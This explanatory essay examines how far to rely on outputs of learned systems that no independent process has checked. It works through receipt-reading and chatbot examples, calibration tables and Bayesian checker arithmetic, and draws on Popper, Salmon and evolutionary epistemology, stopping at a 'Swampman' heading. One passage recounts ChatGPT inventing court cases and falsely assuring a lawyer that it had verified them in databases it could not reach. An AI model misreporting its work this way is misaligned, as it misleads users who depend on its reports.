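# How far to trust the outputs of learned systems that no independent process has checked

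## What does it mean to rely on an output that nothing has checked?

A learned system is a computer program whose developers, instead of writing out its behaviour by hand, use a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, against a body of data and keep the settings that score well. Spam filters, translation programs and chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose systems for work and learning. Many of the systems' answers go into a letter, a spreadsheet or a decision without anyone checking them.

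A phone app might use a neural network to turn a photograph of a receipt into a line in an expense claim. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, the developers feed in thousands of receipts whose totals people have already typed out. Wherever the app's total differs from the typed one, an algorithm shifts the weights a little to make the error smaller. The score that training improves, here agreement with the typed totals, is called the training objective. An output is what the finished program produces for a new input, say "£43.80". Nobody wrote a rule for finding the total, and no part of the program compares £43.80 with the paper receipt. The developers have only a record that these weights scored well on the training receipts.

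### Three stages in the making of a language model

A language model is a learned system that produces text. Its developers train it in stages, usually with a different objective at each. The companies behind the leading models do not publish the full details of their training, so the clearest information comes from open projects, especially those of the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and code along with its models.

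A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports running this stage on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, it took about 47 of the 56 days of training, counting two short extensions on selected text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling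 law and the calendar for 2009. The name was correct, but training scores correct names and web clutter in the same way, by how well they match what people have written.

Preference tuning follows a shorter step in which the model learns the question-and-answer format from worked examples. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. They then adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A newer method skips the second network and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. The raters may be people or other language models. Either way, the score measures what raters prefer, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective".

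The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model answers a problem, and a program tests the answer. The model receives a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. In mathematics, the test compares the final result with a known solution. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. On the smallest Tülu 3 model, this stage raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.3 to 87.6, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, went from 29.3 to 29.1. The PopQA result is hardly surprising, since the stage trained on mathematics and precise instructions and included no check on facts of that sort.

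Real training recipes are more complicated than three stages. Lambert describes many rounds of each stage, and some 2026 models whose developers train around ten specialist models and then merge them into one. The checker in the last stage runs during training. When a user later asks a question, no checker runs unless somebody has built one into the product, so even a heavily tested model can give an answer that nothing has tested.

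### Reliability, calibration and independent checks

Reliability is the share of true outputs a process produces under stated conditions. Those conditions matter a lot. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) also starts from the share of outputs that are true, and argues that a single percentage makes no sense for a chatbot. A figure for ChatGPT can't be used to infer one for Google's Gemini. The company that runs a chatbot may have altered the model since the last conversation. The error rate also varies with the topic and with small changes in the wording of the prompt.

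He is right about the single figure, but he seems too quick to set the statistical question aside. The developers of the receipt app can freeze one version, restrict it to one task and count errors. A hospital that uses a language model for one kind of letter can do much the same. His objection is strongest for open-ended conversation, where it is unclear which past answers a new one should be grouped with, and so there is often no reliability figure to report.

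Calibration is the match between the confidence a system displays and how often its answers are right. When a calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true.

| System | Confidence displayed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 600 |
| B | 99% on every answer | 900 |
| C | 95% on 500 answers, 25% on the other 500 | 475 and 125, together 600 |

System A is calibrated but not very reliable. System B is right far more often than A, but it is badly calibrated, so a user who takes its 99% at face value expects ten mistakes and gets a hundred. System C is calibrated and right exactly as often as A, but it is much more useful because the user can keep the 500 answers marked 95% and look up the rest. A user therefore can't tell which answers to use from calibration alone, because a system like A can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer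 the same label, right or wrong.

An independent check is a test that the output could have failed and whose errors have different causes from the output's errors. Some things that people commonly take for checks fail one of these conditions. A filter that confirms that the receipt app has produced a number with two decimal places will pass nearly any wrong total. Running the app again on the same photograph could in principle reveal a difference, but if glare hid a digit the first time, it will hide it the second time. Comparing the total with the bank statement is an independent check, because glare on a photograph doesn't affect the bank's records. Independence also comes in degrees. A colleague who reads the paper receipt avoids the glare but can still misread faded ink.

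Magnus recounts a case in which a lawyer treated a chatbot's confirmation of its own answer as a check. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and that they were in the legal databases, which it could not access. The same process that generated plausible case names could equally generate a plausible confirmation, so the second answer was not independent of the first. Looking the cases up himself would have been an independent check, and it would have shown at once that they did not exist.

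### Three meanings of "unchecked"

People call an answer unchecked in at least three quite different situations, and the receipt app can supply all of them.

Suppose a firm puts 10,000 receipts a month through the app. Its accountant draws 200 at random, checks the app's totals against the paper receipts and finds six wrong. The app was right on 97% of the sample, and its accuracy for the whole month is probably between about 94% and 99%. Your taxi receipt was not among the 200, so nobody has checked its total. But it had the same chance of being drawn as any other, so the accountant's figure applies to it unless you know something that sets it apart, such as a coffee stain across the total.

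Now suppose that the accountant did her checking last year, when every receipt came from a supermarket till, and that you have just photographed a handwritten restaurant bill. The 97% figure applies only to the supermarket receipts. The app may be just as accurate on handwriting, but you can't tell from her sample, because it contains none. In this situation, people have checked similar answers only on easier or older cases.

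People very often rely on language model outputs that nothing has checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems that do impressively on tests tend to do worse in real use, partly because many tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and partly because test questions leak into training data. Lambert and colleagues found such leaks in several public training sets and removed the overlapping material. They also set aside some tests and did not look at the scores while developing the model. This protects against tuning the model to those tests, but it does not make the tests more like what users will ask.

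Finally, suppose that the app prints an estimate of the meal's emissions, 3.1 kg of carbon dioxide, beside the restaurant bill. Its developers trained this feature to match a table of average emissions for each type of shop. Nobody has ever checked any of its estimates against the measured emissions of a particular meal. The feature might be quite good, but its reliability is unknown. A high score in training does not change that, because the score measures only agreement with the table.

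The taxi fare, the restaurant total and the carbon estimate appear on the same screen in the same type. The problem is worse with text. Magnus points out that readers use style as evidence, since someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the style and the subject together. A model trained on existing prose learns the style whether or not its content is right, so a reader cannot tell from an answer which of the three situations applies. The reader has to learn that from somebody who knows what was tested and on which cases.

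### Relying on a thing

Relying on an unchecked output doesn't require trusting it as one person trusts another. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) notes that trusting a person and trusting an object both involve reliance, but a device that lets you down only disappoints you, whereas a person also betrays you. You can also rely on someone's work without trusting them. Pritchard gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work, which gives you good reason to rely on the result but no reason to trust the adviser. He argues that current chatbots cannot be trusted as people are, because a trustworthy informant must present what it believes to be true and chatbots have no beliefs, though he grants that some researchers disagree about whether chatbots understand anything. We can assess reliance without settling that dispute. We only need to ask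 how often outputs of this kind are true in these conditions and, on Pritchard's view, whether they could easily have been false.

The tax adviser has a boss who audits him, but for many outputs of learned systems the only comparable assurance is the training itself. Training selects a process for scoring well, and the question is how much evidence that gives us that its next answer is true.

Using a model's score to judge its next answer means assuming that the score tracked the truth and that the next case is like the scored ones. Picking the model with the best score can also make that score misleadingly high. Lambert advises developers to repeat a training run with around ten settings and several random starting points and keep the best model, but warns that some of the apparent gain may be noise in the test. Suppose ten models are each right 80% of the time, and each takes a 200-question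 test with its errors falling at random. The best of the ten will typically score about 84%, but its chance of getting the next question right is still 80%, the same as for the other nine.

These problems are more serious for some systems than for others. The receipt app, when reading printed receipts, was scored on whether its totals matched those people had typed from the paper, and next month's receipts look much like last month's. A chatbot asked whether two medicines are safe together was scored partly on how much raters liked its answers, and the question may be unlike any that anyone has tested.

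## If every source can err, what does a check add?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about two medicines can ring a pharmacist, but pharmacists and the people who write their reference works make mistakes too, so the call may seem to replace one doubtful source with another. Several philosophers accept that every source can err and conclude that we need checks all the more, but they disagree about what a passed test gives us reason to expect.

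### Fallibilism and scepticism

Fallibilism is the view that any belief may be mistaken and that knowledge does not need certainty. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word, wrote in the 1890s that our knowledge "swims, as it were, in a continuum of uncertainty and indeterminacy". He thought we could never establish the exact value of any measurement or ratio, which would include the accountant's 97% for the receipt app.

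The physicist David Deutsch takes the view further in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013). He imagines a Catholic who believes that the pope is infallible when he makes a certain kind of formal declaration, and who hears the pope declare that there is no force of gravity. Before obeying, the believer has to establish that the speaker was the pope, that the declaration met the formal requirements, that his list of those requirements has no misprint, and that he has understood the Latin. He could be wrong about any of these. He decides that the statement is too absurd to be a real declaration, and he is right, because he has walked in on a rehearsal. An infallible source is no help to people who can only recognise and understand it fallibly. The same would hold for a flawless chatbot, since its users could still misread an answer or ask the wrong question.

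Fallibilism is easy to confuse with scepticism, the view that we have no better reason to believe a thing than to believe its opposite. Deutsch argues that the two are incompatible, because the idea of an error makes sense only if there is a truth to miss. Alan Musgrave, a philosopher in the tradition of Karl Popper, accepts scepticism about certainty but rejects scepticism about rationality (*Responses*, 2006). He observes that sceptics have excellent criticisms of our attempts to prove our beliefs, but none of the beliefs themselves. A new safety warning about one of the tablets would give you a reason to think the pharmacist wrong, but a sceptic's point that you haven't proved her right would not.

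Deutsch also claims that a patient should ask whether anyone has tried hard to find errors in the proposed treatment, and whether they took account of anything unusual about her case, rather than whether she or her physician is more likely to be right. This is good advice for a patient who can follow the arguments, but much less useful to one who needs to know tonight whether to take two tablets together. Deutsch rejects the question about likelihood because nothing can infallibly tell us what is probable. That's true, but a fallibilist can use a fallible estimate of probability, just as she uses other fallible knowledge. The accountant's 97% is a conjecture about the app that her sample could have refuted. She can use the figure for now and drop it if next month's sample comes out at 80%.

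### Popper's four steps

Much of this comes from Popper himself. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he proposed that we stop asking which sources of knowledge are the most reliable and ask instead: "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, described the growth of knowledge as a sequence of four steps:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory offered to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from the theory, and P2 is the new problem that usually results.

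In *Rational Prediction*, Wesley Salmon (1981), a sharp critic of Popper, describes a physicist on an aeroplane who asks a boy with a helium balloon which way it will move when the plane accelerates (P1). The boy expects it to move to the back, like anything else that is free to move (TT), and several adults agree. The plane accelerates and the balloon moves forward (EE). The new problem is to explain why (P2). The air in the cabin is heavier than helium and gets pressed towards the back, so the balloon moves forward for much the same reason that balloons rise.

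Popper measured progress by how much deeper and less expected P2 is than P1. If P2 turns out to be P1 in disguise, the theory has only shifted the problem. He also advised proposing several tentative theories at once and criticising each. He thought the sequence fitted the evolution of species as well as the growth of science.

On this view, an output that nobody has tested is a tentative theory, whatever produced it. In *Machine Guessing*, David Miller, a former student of Popper's, extends the point to learning machines. He argues that any conclusion that goes beyond deduction is either a plain guess or the product of a procedure that somebody guessed would suit the task. Training a network on receipts would be a procedure of that kind. The developers guessed that this network, with these receipts and this objective, would do well on new receipts, so the £43.80 it prints is a guess too.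 Miller is right that the output is a guess, but so is a call on a coin toss, and a firm deciding which outputs to check needs to know that the receipt app is right far more often.

Past tests can refute a general theory but cannot prove it. However many white swans we have seen, the next could be black, and that one bird would refute "all swans are white". In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past observations give us no logical ground for any conclusion about cases we have not observed, not even for calling it probable. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Popper accepted Hume's argument. He called a theory that had stood up to severe tests corroborated, but insisted that corroboration was only a report on past performance. The app got 194 of the accountant's 200 receipts right, but on Popper's view nothing follows from that about your taxi fare.

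### Salmon's objection

Salmon thinks that this leaves Popper with no account of rational prediction. To predict anything, we combine a general theory with some facts and deduce what will happen. But any set of past observations is compatible with an endless number of theories. Compare these two:

- The app reads about 97% of till receipts correctly.
- The app reads about 97% of till receipts correctly until the end of this month, and half of them after that.

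Two hypotheses fit every check so far but disagree about next month. Nobody takes the second hypothesis seriously, but Salmon asks what entitles a follower of Popper to dismiss it when making a prediction. A report on past tests contains no forecast. If it did, it would be an inductive claim, which Popper ruled out.

Popper could say that scientists prefer theories that are highly informative and well tested. Salmon does not dispute this for theoretical purposes. A scientist can learn a lot when a bold prediction fails, as the passengers did from the balloon, but a person who acts on a prediction wants it to come true and needs a reason to expect that it will.

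John Watkins, who defended Popper, replied that it is rational to choose the better corroborated of two theories because there is nothing else to go on. Salmon answers that one could also toss a coin or pick the theory that comes first alphabetically. Watkins must mean that there is no other *rational* basis, and he has not shown that corroboration is one. Popper had also written that, because no other method is more rational, it is not irrational to trust science. Salmon points out that if all methods were equally baseless, one could say the same in defence of Chinese fortune cookies.

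### The replies

Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, since nobody can show one to be true, but that we should prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action. He added that rational people use well-tested theories to criticise a plan before they carry it out. Someone who checked a plan to take both tablets against a pharmacology that lists the pair as dangerous would reject the plan.

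Popper advised acting on the best-tested theory, but he denied that tests have any bearing on future performance. Salmon objects that Popper therefore cannot offer a theory's tests as a reason for using it to predict. Popper protested that theories do make predictions, even though reports of their tests do not. Salmon grants this, but points out that a sign reading "No smoking, please" may well keep a room free of smoke without predicting anything. Popper's advice makes no prediction either, but it determines which predictions people act on, so it needs a defence.

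Frederick (2020), a supporter of Popper, reaches a similar conclusion in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*. He argues that the advice to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if we expect that theory to go on succeeding, which is induction again. He would instead permit us to act either on the theory or against it. Galileo did the latter when he built a telescope even though the best optical theory of the day ruled one out. This permission seems right for experimenters but too generous for everyone else. Frederick remarks that someone can try to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies without jumping from a tenth-storey window. It is hard to see why she should prefer another test unless she expects the law to hold.

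Miller thinks Hume showed that nobody can justify a general theory, so we should stop asking for justification. In his view, we learn from experience only that we have made a mistake, and rationality consists in looking for mistakes and responding to them. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help the person with the tablets very much. Miller can tell her that a piece of advice hasn't been refuted so far, but not whether that makes it a better bet.

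Musgrave concedes more than Miller. He distinguishes a reason for a claim, which would show that the claim is true or probably true, from a reason for believing it. He thinks people who have searched seriously for errors in a claim and found none have a good reason to believe it for the time being, but no reason for the claim itself. He also holds that it is reasonable to trust what other people tell you unless you have a specific reason not to, so a child who believes in Father Christmas on her parents' word is reasonable even though her belief is false. He makes an exception for people who are able to criticise what they hear and don't bother. The exception applies to the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its court cases were real, since he could have looked them up.

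Musgrave's rule has the considerable advantage that people can follow it. But it seems to need some connection between surviving criticism and being true. Without one, it is unclear why surviving criticism should be a reason to believe anything, and with one, Musgrave is letting past tests count in favour of future success. Schramm reaches the same dilemma in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, where he argues that Popper's approach either offers no solution to the problem of induction, as in Miller's version, or becomes a form of induction, as in Musgrave's. Musgrave would answer that this objection assumes a reason for believing a claim must also show that the claim is true or likely, which he denies. That is a fair answer to someone who demands proof, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to improve her odds.

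So Salmon's objection stands, but it doesn't answer Hume's argument, which is as much a problem for Salmon as for Popper. No record of tests can prove that the next case will be like the tested ones, but people can look for cases that aren't. The accountant who checked the app only on supermarket receipts can photograph twenty handwritten bills and see how it does.

### What an imperfect check adds

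In the dispute over corroboration, Musgrave reports, the philosopher Deborah Mayo counts a test as severe if the result would be very improbable were the hypothesis false. A test of a single output is therefore severe if wrong outputs seldom pass it. By this standard, the filter for two decimal places is a very weak test and the bank statement is a fairly severe one. Musgrave adds that the facts someone used to construct a theory cannot also support it. A line drawn through two measured points is bound to fit them. The receipt app's score on its training receipts is weak evidence for much the same reason.

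Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, and two checkers each pass 95% of the right ones. One checker is independent of the system and catches 80% of the errors. The other shares the system's blind spots and catches only 20%.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Independent checker | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Right and passed | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong and passed | 20 | 80 |
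| Chance that a passed output is right | 0.977 | 0.914 |
| Right and rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong and rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that a rejected output is wrong | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The independent checker accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones, but it still cuts the chance of error in the outputs the user keeps from 10% to 2.3%. A checker that shares the system's blind spots cuts it only to 8.6%, and a user who discarded everything that checker rejected would throw away more right answers than wrong ones.

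The general formula is short. If r is the share of outputs that are right, s the share of right outputs that pass and c the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, then

chance that a passed output is right = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)).

A checker can add information even when it is less accurate than the system it checks. The argument that checks are pointless because checkers err assumes otherwise. The checker with shared blind spots gives the correct verdict on 875 of the 1,000 outputs, while the system gets 900 right, yet a pass from the checker still raises the chance of a right answer a little. A pass is informative whenever right outputs pass more often than wrong ones do. In this example, a pass would become worthless only if the checker caught just 5% of the errors, because right and wrong outputs would then pass equally often.

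A fallible check can be useful even if no further check backs it up. Suppose a second checker has the same error rates as the independent one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. About 812 right outputs and 4 wrong ones would pass both, so a passed output would be right with probability 0.995. People can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is small enough for their purpose. But if the second checker misses the same 20 errors as the first, all 20 still get through and the second check adds nothing. Researchers have to measure how far two models' errors overlap in practice.

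The rates in such a calculation can also be wrong. An estimate that a checker catches 80% of errors has to come from planting known errors or carefully reviewing a sample. If the true rate were 60%, a passed output would be right with probability 0.955 instead of 0.977, which is still better than with no check.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

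Suppose that the app misreads 3% of receipts, that a clerk who compares its total with the paper receipt catches 80% of the mistakes, and that a mistake on an ordinary lunch receipt costs the firm £5. Checking one receipt then saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × £5, or 12p. If the check takes a minute of the clerk's time, at a cost of 40p, it loses money on lunch receipts. On hotel bills, where a mistake might cost £60, the same check saves £1.44, which is well above its cost. If the clerk looked only at the app's enlarged copy of the photograph, tended to miss the same mistakes as the app and caught only 20% of them, the saving on a hotel bill would fall to 36p, less than the check costs.

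The cost of checking should include false alarms. If the clerk wrongly queries 5% of the correct totals and each query takes another two minutes to sort out, that adds about 4p per receipt. The loss avoided should include only what the firm can still prevent, so a check made after the firm has paid is worth less.

For the two medicines, a check can be worthwhile even if an error is unlikely, because the harm could be serious. Suppose that the chatbot is wrong on such questions 2% of the time, that a pharmacist would catch 90% of its mistakes, and that the patient would pay £5,000 to avoid the harm. A ten-minute call to the pharmacist is then worth £90 to the patient.

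The rule, when applied to one output at a time, leaves out what people learn from the errors they catch. In Popper's scheme, a caught error raises a new problem. If the clerk notices that the app drops the last digit whenever a receipt is creased, its developers can fix the fault for every later user. So a few lunch receipts may be worth checking even though no single check is worthwhile by itself. Deutsch quotes the physicist John Wheeler's remark that our whole problem is "to make the mistakes as fast as possible", and adds that where mistakes hurt, we should make them in theory or in the laboratory whenever we can. A firm can do something similar by running the app beside its old manual process for a month before it pays any claim based on the app's output alone.

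The rule is hardest to use where nobody knows the chance of error, as with the app's carbon estimates. If that chance could be anything from 1% to 50%, the value of a check could vary fiftyfold. Measuring the emissions of twenty meals would cost far more than any one estimate is worth, but it would give the firm its first rough figure for the chance of error.

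## How can selection produce knowledge?

In all the checks described so far, a person compares an output with something else. Nobody has done this for a chimpanzee's eyes, yet chimpanzees find their way around very well. Several psychologists, biologists and philosophers explain this by selection. Many variants arise, the world eliminates those that fit it badly, and the survivors carry information about the world even though no one has judged whether it is true.

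This approach is called evolutionary epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates two claims that people often treat as one, although either could be true without the other. The first is that natural selection made our senses and brains reliable, and the second is that ideas and scientific theories also develop by selection.

### Blind variation and selective retention

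The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out the general scheme in 1960 and reprinted its core in his last paper, published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). The scheme has three parts: something that produces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way of preserving and copying the variants that pass. In biology, mutation produces the variation, differences in survival and reproduction determine which variants pass, and genes preserve the result. The immune system works similarly within one lifetime, producing a huge variety of antibodies and multiplying those that happen to bind to an invader.

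Campbell called the variation blind, meaning that the process producing the variants has no information about which will succeed, though some variants may be more likely than others. His argument is about gains in knowledge beyond what an organism could have deduced from what it already knew. If it had foreseen the right answer, it would have been using knowledge it already had, and we would have to ask where that came from. So a real gain has to begin without foresight. The attempts that succeed are as blind at the start as those that fail, and only the environment they meet determines which succeed.

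He drew three conclusions from this. First, every real increase in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. Second, the processes that shorten the search, such as sight, are themselves products of earlier blind variation. Third, each shortcut itself involves a blind search. Critics have mostly attacked the third conclusion.

### Seeing a wall instead of walking into it

In a 1974 paper, Campbell arranged the ways of gaining knowledge in ten levels, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes each one. At the lowest level, organisms without memory, such as bacteria, move about until they happen on food.

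An animal that cannot see, in a walled yard with one gap, has to try different directions until it happens to get through. The wall eliminates the bad paths, but each failure uses energy and may injure the animal. An animal with eyes can reject the blocked directions without taking a step, because the light reflected from the wall differs from the light coming through the gap. Campbell called sight a vicarious selector because it substitutes for the riskier and more tiring test of trying each path. A bat's echolocation and a blind person's cane also replace collisions with tests that take less effort and carry less risk.

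Here are six of Campbell's levels, applied to the wall:

| Level | What varies | What eliminates the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind movement | The animal's path | Collision with the wall |
| Sight | The direction of gaze | Light reflected from the wall |
| Thought with the scene in view | Imagined routes | What the animal sees |
| Thought from memory | Imagined routes | The remembered layout |
| Imitation | Another animal's attempts | That animal's collisions |
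| Science | Hypotheses about the wall | Experiments and criticism |

Between 1913 and 1920, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food behind bars or a window, so that an animal had to move away from the food to reach it. Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, reports that chickens succeeded only when their frantic running brought them by chance to a place where they could see the way round. Chimpanzees solved such problems intelligently, and in Köhler's tests they often paused, then carried out the whole solution in one go.

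Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a selector can itself vary and be selected, either by a selector above it or, in the case of eyes, by the world. Animals whose eyes led them into walls left fewer descendants. This is why Campbell thought a glance could provide knowledge even though no collision had tested it.

A vicarious selector is faster than what it replaces, but it need not be more accurate. Sight can substitute for collision because most things that block light also block movement. Birds fly into windows because glass lets light through but still blocks movement. Fog blocks light, but a bird can fly through it. The eyes work normally in both cases, but the usual link between blocking light and blocking movement doesn't hold.

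Popper made a similar point in *Objective Knowledge*, where he compared an amoeba with Einstein. Both proceed by trial and error, but Einstein looks for his errors, while the amoeba merely dislikes them. Einstein can write down a theory and let criticism destroy it, but a serious mistake may kill the amoeba. Like the amoeba, a firm that pays every expense claim straight from the receipt app and waits for complaints discovers errors only after acting on them.

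### Inherited expectations

Animals inherit much of what they rely on. Immanuel Kant argued that people bring certain categories, such as cause and effect, to experience instead of learning them from it. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz agreed that each individual has such categories from birth, but held that the species had acquired them by natural selection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the brain to a horse's hoof. The hoof fits the steppe because horses evolved there, not because it determines the shape of the ground, and the horse stumbles when the ground changes in a way that nothing prepared it for.

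Lorenz therefore thought inborn expectations could be wrong, as did Campbell, who gave the example of a fruit tree in New England. The tree has inherited rules for responding to temperature and day length, which survived selection from among the many rules of earlier trees. Like all inherited rules, they fit past environments, so a late frost can still destroy a year's crop even though they match the seasons fairly well.

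The American philosopher W. V. Quine used selection to explain why our guesses about new cases turn out right as often as they do. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he wrote that creatures whose inductions are persistently wrong tend to die before they reproduce. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had made much the same point about perception in 1963, in a passage quoted in *What Can We Know?*. He wrote that a monkey that misperceived the branch it was jumping for soon died, and so did not become one of our ancestors.

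Quine's remark helps to explain why nobody takes seriously the hypothesis that the receipt app will start getting half of all receipts wrong next month. Our ancestors did well by expecting more of the same, and we inherited that tendency. But this does not answer Hume, because the claim that the tendency will keep working is itself an induction. Quine knew this and was not bothered, since he wanted to explain induction using science rather than defend it from outside. Campbell wrote that he had always sided with the sceptics on the traditional question of justification. Explaining how selection produced a reliable sense assumes that the world is roughly as we think it is, so the explanation cannot prove that assumption.

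### What a trait is for

*The Organization of Knowledge*, a critique of Campbell's work, points out that he never explains how a vicarious selector relates to the thing it stands in for. Many things besides a wall affect the light that reaches an animal's eye, including the time of day and the dust in the air. Campbell's scheme doesn't explain why we should say that the animal sees a wall, and that it has made a mistake if there isn't one.

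Several philosophers answer by asking what a trait is for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Karen Neander's 1991 definition of this kind of function, called a selected-effect function. The function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes for those parts.

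On this definition, a thing can have a function that it does not perform. A pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. A thing can also lose a function over time. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but flight is no longer their function.

The encyclopedia illustrates why this matters for error with the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If a belief is about whatever causes it, Joan's belief is about cats or small foxes, and she has made no mistake, because anything that could fool her counts as part of what her belief is about. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed instead that a representation is about whatever it has the function of indicating. In his sense, a state indicates a cat only if there is a cat and, under the background conditions, the state guarantees that there is one. But a state can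 have the function of indicating cats and still fail to indicate one, as Joan's did.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, extended the idea of function beyond natural selection to things that people copy from one another and to new items produced by mechanisms that already have a function. Dretske also included functions that an animal acquires through conditioning during its life. A belief can therefore have a function even if it is about a kind of object that no ancestor encountered.

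### A default right to rely

Peter Graham, in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), uses these functions to say when people may rely on a faculty they have never tested. If a faculty has the function of reliably forming true beliefs and is working normally, its owner has a default right to rely on it. She needs no argument for trusting her eyes, but she loses the right if she learns something that casts doubt on them, such as that someone has put drops in them.

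This account of ordinary perception is attractive because hardly anyone could say how often their own eyesight is right, and a child who had to work that out before believing what she saw could never start learning. But a trait can have a function without performing it reliably. Millikan's standard example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all sperm fail. Natural selection kept sperm because the few that succeeded were enough for reproduction.

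A model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the same thing can happen with a sense. An animal does better to respond to a detector than to ignore it if

hit rate / false alarm rate > (chance of no wall × cost of a needless turn) / (chance of a wall × cost of a collision).

Suppose there is a wall ahead on one step in ten. In dim light the animal's eyes register 80% of the walls, but they also falsely register a wall on 20% of the open steps, so the left side is 4. If a collision is ten times as harmful as a needless turn, the right side is 0.9, and the animal does better using its eyes than always walking straight on. Always turning away would also be worse than using its eyes. Yet only 31% of the walls it registers are real, because open steps are much more common. If a collision were no more harmful than a needless turn, the right side would be 9, and the animal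 would do better to always walk straight on. The model leaves out the resources the animal needs to grow and use its eyes.

Graham can reply that occasional success is not enough, even if it happens often enough for selection to favour it. The faculty must have been selected for forming true beliefs *reliably*, and the sperm's function is not like that. This answers the sperm example, but it makes the default right harder to establish, since somebody has to find out that reliability was part of what selection favoured. Graham also holds that the right survives when a faculty works normally in an abnormal environment. Someone who has never heard of glass does nothing wrong in taking a glass door for an open doorway, but she can still be hurt when she walks into it. A person deciding whether to act on an output will care more about that kind of harm than about whether the belief was blameless.

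### Does thought really vary blindly?

Campbell's scheme seems to describe how bacteria evolve better than how scientists develop ideas. Heintz argues in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* that new ideas do not arise blindly, because some of the factors that produce an idea also make it succeed. A mutation results from molecular events unrelated to whether the organism will thrive. Newton, by contrast, invented the calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its use in mechanics helped it spread. Other scientists could also understand it because their minds and background knowledge were similar to his.

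Campbell had anticipated part of this. He agreed that a blind search through every possible thought would take far too long, and that people use shortcuts such as rules of thumb and inborn knowledge. But he argued that the shortcuts themselves came from blind variation, and that a smaller blind search goes on inside them. Heintz accepts the first claim for evolved abilities but doubts that it covers learned skills. He rejects the second as a psychological claim with little evidence. Brains evolved to make quick decisions with little energy, so he finds it implausible that they contain a general-purpose blind search with shortcuts added.

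Cziko's defence of Campbell uses a puzzle of Köhler's. A rectangle sits inside a circle, with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. Once you draw the diagonal from the centre, the answer is obvious: that line is a radius, and a rectangle's diagonals are equal, so the length is the radius. Köhler wondered what makes us draw that line before we can know that it will help. Cziko suggests that the brain tries one arrangement after another until it recognises a solution. Knowledge of geometry narrows the range of attempts, but within that range they are blind, because the solver can't tell in advance which will work.

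"Blind" now means little more than "not known to be right". In *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of the same book, Cziko concedes that one version of the claim is true by definition, but he thinks evidence could refute another. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, treats blindness as a matter of degree. He gives each idea three values between 0 and 1: how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it proves, and how far the person knew beforehand that it would be useful. The product measures how sighted the idea was. If a mechanic hears a familiar rattle and immediately thinks of a loose exhaust, her idea might score 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.81. An equally useful idea scores 0 if she knew nothing beforehand about whether it would work.

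Heintz seems to be right about scientists, and this affects how far anyone can rely on an idea that survives a test. Campbell credited a belief's validity to the selection that weeds out its rivals, not to the skill that produced the candidates. But suppose a test passes 95% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. If 1% of the ideas tested are right, an idea that passes has about a 5% chance of being right. If half are right, the chance is 83%. Foresight can therefore make the ideas that pass the same test much more reliable, by raising the share of candidates that are right. Campbell could still fairly say that we know the foresight is good only because earlier tests favoured it.

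### Swampman

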